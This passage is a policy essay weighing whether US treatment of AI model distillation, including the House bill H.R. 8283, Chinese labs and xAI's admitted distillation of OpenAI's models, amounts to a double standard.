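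The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about alleged distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February.

The cable and the memo both predate Musk's testimony, so they can't show that officials heard about xAI's distillation and ignored it. Officials' statements after the testimony are a better test of whether they apply different standards.

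In July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, he again distinguished between two kinds of distillation in a post on X, which Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes. He wrote that legitimate distillation into smaller models "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but he called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" unacceptable.

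That wording contains nothing about the distiller's nationality, and a company in California could meet every part of it. Whether xAI meets the test depends on how much it took from OpenAI and whether it hid what it was doing. An official applying the test evenly would ask xAI about both.

### Whom the House bill could sanction

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 April with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the China committee.

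The bill would create the category of a "model extraction attack". A company commits one if it extracts a closed model's abilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, and does any one of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional blocks
- uses false or unauthorised credentials
- breaks a term of service that specifically forbids using the model's outputs to train another

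Under the bill, breaking the provider's terms is enough to make distillation an attack, even if the customer gave its real name and paid for access. If xAI trained Grok on answers it bought from OpenAI through an ordinary account, that probably meets the bill's definition.

But the bill would allow sanctions only against an "entity of concern", which it defines as "any foreign person or entity" that meets one of three conditions. The first is that it is based in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or has a parent company there. The second is that somebody based there controls it. The third is that it is conducting a model extraction attack on an American company's closed model, wherever the entity is based.

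The sponsors very likely meant the third condition to cover only foreign people and entities, since the bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries. *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, also describes the targets as foreign entities. The sanctions would rest on an emergency-powers law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. The grammar leaves a small doubt, because if "foreign" describes only "person" and not "entity", the condition would also cover American companies, including xAI.

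Here is how the bill would probably apply to five distillers of Claude:

| Distiller | Could the bill lead to sanctions? |
|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai that uses false accounts | Yes |
| A start-up in Paris that pays in its own name but breaks Anthropic's terms | Yes |
| An American company that pays in its own name but breaks Anthropic's terms | No |
| An American company that uses false accounts | No |
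| A Chinese university that has Anthropic's permission | No |

The start-up in Paris is the most revealing case because it comes from an allied country and deceived nobody, yet the US government could freeze its American assets. The bill would not cover an American company, even one that lied about its identity. A rule aimed only at China's military, or only at deception, would not treat the two companies this way.

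The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that otherwise views the bill favorably, objects that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Because each company writes its own terms, a clause that Anthropic's lawyers add to a contract could determine which foreign companies the president may sanction under the bill.

The bill would give the government a lot of discretion. The government would have 180 days to identify attackers and would then publish a list of them. The president "may" freeze a listed company's assets but doesn't have to. For attacks after that first assessment, officials would also have to vote on whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. Just Security sees the discretion as useful, because Washington could offer to withhold penalties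 if the Chinese companies stopped. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies.

Officials could put a company on the list without publishing the evidence. They would consult the American labs but couldn't publish a lab's confidential information without its permission. Just Security hopes the process would produce specific findings on how much each Chinese company relies on distillation, in a debate that has so far depended on what the targeted labs disclose. It might, but a lab that doesn't want to publish its logs now could still keep them out of the public report. xAI would be in a stronger position if OpenAI sued it, because OpenAI would have to present its evidence in court, where xAI could challenge it.

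### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Musk testified eight days later, so the committee didn't have his admission when it voted.

In June Huizenga offered the bill again as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would attach it to the House's annual defence bill. The new version makes the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, responsible for the assessment and the list. It keeps the same definitions of an attack and an entity of concern, so seven weeks after the testimony Huizenga had not widened the bill to cover American distillers.

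The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 and sent it to the Senate, which was stalled on its own version, as MeriTalk reported. An amendment offered in the House may not have been adopted, and any that was would still need the Senate's agreement and the president's signature. In mid-November Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass H.R. 8283, which suggests it had not become law by then.

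A second proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came in October from the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides. It would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped the field advance.

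Harrigan's reasons are mostly economic. He told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to twelve months behind, copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend", and overtake when the American market falters. An American company could follow this strategy too, and OpenAI would lose the same customers to it. The guidance might be more even-handed than the bill, because a method that detects coordinated accounts should work whoever runs them.

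### How the labs have treated xAI

The American labs object to distillation for different reasons, some of which apply to xAI. OpenAI told Congress in its February letter that China should not advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation" (Michigan Public, 2026). That objection is about who benefits, so it doesn't cover an American competitor. Anthropic said distillation becomes a problem when competitors use it to acquire powerful capabilities. By that principle, xAI's conduct was also a problem, because xAI is a competitor.

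OpenAI's best-known public accusations are against Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek in February, and in September, five months after Musk testified, it published its account of Moonshot's campaign. If OpenAI has complained about xAI, it may have done so privately. A provider can close accounts, tighten its monitoring or send a lawyer's letter without announcing it. OpenAI also had particular reason to be careful about what it said while Musk was suing it, and it may still sue xAI.

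Anthropic blocked xAI from its coding models but also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, xAI's owner. Such a deal doesn't show that a lab approves of xAI's distillation, since companies often buy from competitors they distrust. Still, it is hard to imagine Anthropic signing a contract that large with Moonshot's owner, and US policy would make it difficult.

So the claim that the labs tolerate xAI's conduct is weaker than it looks. Outsiders can see only that OpenAI put public pressure on DeepSeek, by asking Congress to act against it, and on Moonshot, by publishing its findings about the company. The government's treatment of xAI is easier to judge because its proposed penalties deliberately exclude American companies.

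### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government has used the phrase "double standard" itself. After Kratsios and other officials accused Moonshot in July, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called the threat of sanctions "a classic case of hegemonic behavior". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the claims about Kimi K3.

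The ministry made four main points:

- The accusations lack evidence, and ignore how soon Chinese models came out after the American ones they supposedly copied.
- Many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.
- Large American multinationals describe distillation as a technique the whole industry uses.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

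The first point doesn't fit well with the others. If Chinese companies didn't distil American models, Washington has accused them falsely, but it isn't applying a double standard, because that would mean punishing them for something it lets Americans do. The ministry could be arguing in the alternative, as lawyers do, that Chinese companies didn't distil American models but that, if they did, American companies did the same. CSET notes that the ministry makes both claims in the same statement.

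The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. It also didn't mention Musk, whose sworn testimony would have been much better evidence for a double standard than anything it cited. But Savitt had asked him about OpenAI, so his testimony would have supported only the claim that American companies distil each other.

Beijing's complaint is stronger when it is about motive. Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, coordinated between the US government and industry, and attributes it to unease about China's open models. Washington has turned a commercial dispute about contracts into a matter for diplomats and sanctions officials, which it has not done with xAI. The accusations could still be true, since governments often pursue real offences for mixed reasons.

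In the same month, American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu. Just Security had argued that any serious strategy should include telling Beijing directly what consequences it would face for further campaigns. In its statement, the ministry asked for more dialogue on AI and promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. Talks would at least let the two governments discuss specific accounts and companies that neither wants to discuss in public.

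### The American labs' own training data

Critics also say that the American labs are in no position to complain, because they built their models on other people's work. Johnson pointed out in October that news organisations, writers, artists and others have sued the labs for training on their work without permission or payment. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, had already called the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

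The labs can point to some real differences. Most writers whose articles ended up in training data had published them for anyone to read, and readers of a newspaper's website don't usually sign a contract promising not to learn from it. A model trained on novels also doesn't replace them the way Grok might replace ChatGPT. But some newspapers say chatbots do take their readers, and many websites' terms forbid scraping.

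Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is the closest parallel. Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking users' posts despite Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of breaking its terms and getting around its regional blocks. The court has not decided whether Reddit's allegations are true. If they are, Anthropic did to Reddit much of what it condemns in MiniMax, apart from the thousands of fraudulent accounts.

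*Bartz v. Anthropic* suggests judging how a lab obtained its training material separately from the training itself, a principle that could apply to both xAI and the Chinese labs. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors.

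The labs could defend themselves consistently by drawing the same distinction. They would accept that a competitor may learn from their models' answers, as the labs learned from other people's books, and would object only to false accounts, stolen cards and broken contracts. That position fits their strongest legal claims, but they would have to give up the broader complaint that distillers are taking abilities that belong to the lab that developed them, because novelists and newspapers could make a similar complaint about the labs.

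### American products built on Chinese models

American companies also use many Chinese models. Just Security notes that American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and warns that sanctions on the developers would raise hard questions for those firms. Critics ask why Moonshot may not build on Claude when an American start-up may build on Moonshot's Kimi.

DeepSeek permits American developers to distil its R1 model, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers from distilling Claude. A company that publishes a model's weights under an open licence usually lets anyone change the model and sell products based on it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, and expressly allowed people to use R1's outputs to train other models.

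This also answers most of the ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models. If those models were open and the companies followed the licences, they had permission. Some licences have conditions, such as crediting the original developer, but the ministry didn't allege that any company had broken them.

The White House has a harder problem, because it accuses Moonshot of stealing American technology to build K3, and Moonshot has published K3's weights. If K3 were stolen property, American start-ups building on it would also be using stolen property, whatever Moonshot's licence allowed. Yet according to Axios, the administration backs open-weight models, and its distinction between legitimate and covert distillation could let it act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting those models. That policy is sensible for a breach of contract or a fraud, which concerns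 the people who committed it, but it is much harder to reconcile with an accusation of theft.

### Reasons to treat the cases differently

The best neutral reason for treating the Chinese companies more harshly is deception. A company that returns under a new name after a ban has done something worse than break a promise, whatever its nationality. But the US labs' regional bans complicate this, because xAI's engineers could use the models openly and DeepSeek's couldn't. OpenAI is entitled to choose where it does business, and its regional ban doesn't excuse the lying, but the ban may explain some of the difference in honesty.

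Scale is another neutral reason to treat the labs differently. Investigators with limited time reasonably go after the biggest offenders, and 28.8 million exchanges is a lot. But nobody has published a figure for xAI, and American accusers have also targeted smaller campaigns. OpenAI described Moonshot's 16,000 requests as wide-scale distillation. A company the size of xAI could easily have sent more requests than that to a competitor's model just to grade one round of training.

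The remaining reason is openly about nationality. Governments routinely treat foreign companies differently, for example when deciding who may buy fighter jets or own a telephone network. A Chinese company has to cooperate with the Chinese security services, while an American company answers to American courts and regulators. If that difference creates a risk, a government can act on it without applying a double standard. Treating the start-up in Paris differently is harder to justify on this ground, unless officials can explain what danger it poses.

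The security argument can justify treating xAI and the Chinese labs differently only if officials actually rely on it. Kratsios, Bessent and the security agencies have all used the language of theft, and whether something is theft doesn't depend on the nationality of whoever took it. Officials who object only to strengthening a foreign military can consistently treat the two cases differently, but those who call unauthorised distillation stealing should be willing to say that xAI may have stolen from OpenAI, or explain what xAI did differently.

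If xAI paid openly for a modest number of answers, the government can defend its policy on the grounds of deception and scale, without appealing to nationality. But if xAI used hundreds of false accounts to collect millions of answers, nationality would be the only difference between it and MiniMax.

### Why hypocrisy doesn't make an accusation false

If a restaurant owner hides half his income from the tax office and then reports a competitor for doing the same, the competitor can fairly reply that the owner is in no position to lecture anyone. The owner has lost what philosophers call the standing to blame, but his accusation may still be true. The competitor's reply doesn't explain the money missing from his own accounts, and a tax inspector would still want to see them.

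The same applies to distillation. Whether Anthropic downloaded pirated books doesn't affect whether its logs show that MiniMax distilled Claude, and Musk's testimony doesn't change what DeepSeek's employees did.

Hypocrisy matters more than usual here because much of the evidence is unpublished, and outsiders have to take the labs' word for it. If a lab applies a principle only when doing so benefits it, outsiders have some reason to wonder whether it also interprets ambiguous traffic in its own favor. The lab could restore much of that trust by letting an independent auditor examine the logs.

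The charge of hypocrisy fits xAI much better than OpenAI. Mahmood listed xAI among the accusers of Chinese firms, and Musk's AI business bans distillation in its own terms. Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, but he offered no evidence that OpenAI had distilled anybody. By his own account, xAI distilled OpenAI's models, so his admission makes OpenAI look like a victim of American as well as Chinese competitors.

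The US government could be at fault for selective enforcement, though not for distilling models itself. Selective enforcement is unfair to the people singled out even when they are guilty. A police officer who stops only foreign drivers is unfair to a foreigner who really was speeding, and could fix that by stopping local drivers as well or by letting everybody go. Washington could likewise investigate xAI or drop its case against the Chinese companies. Which of these someone prefers will depend on whether they think distillation is a serious wrong or harmless.
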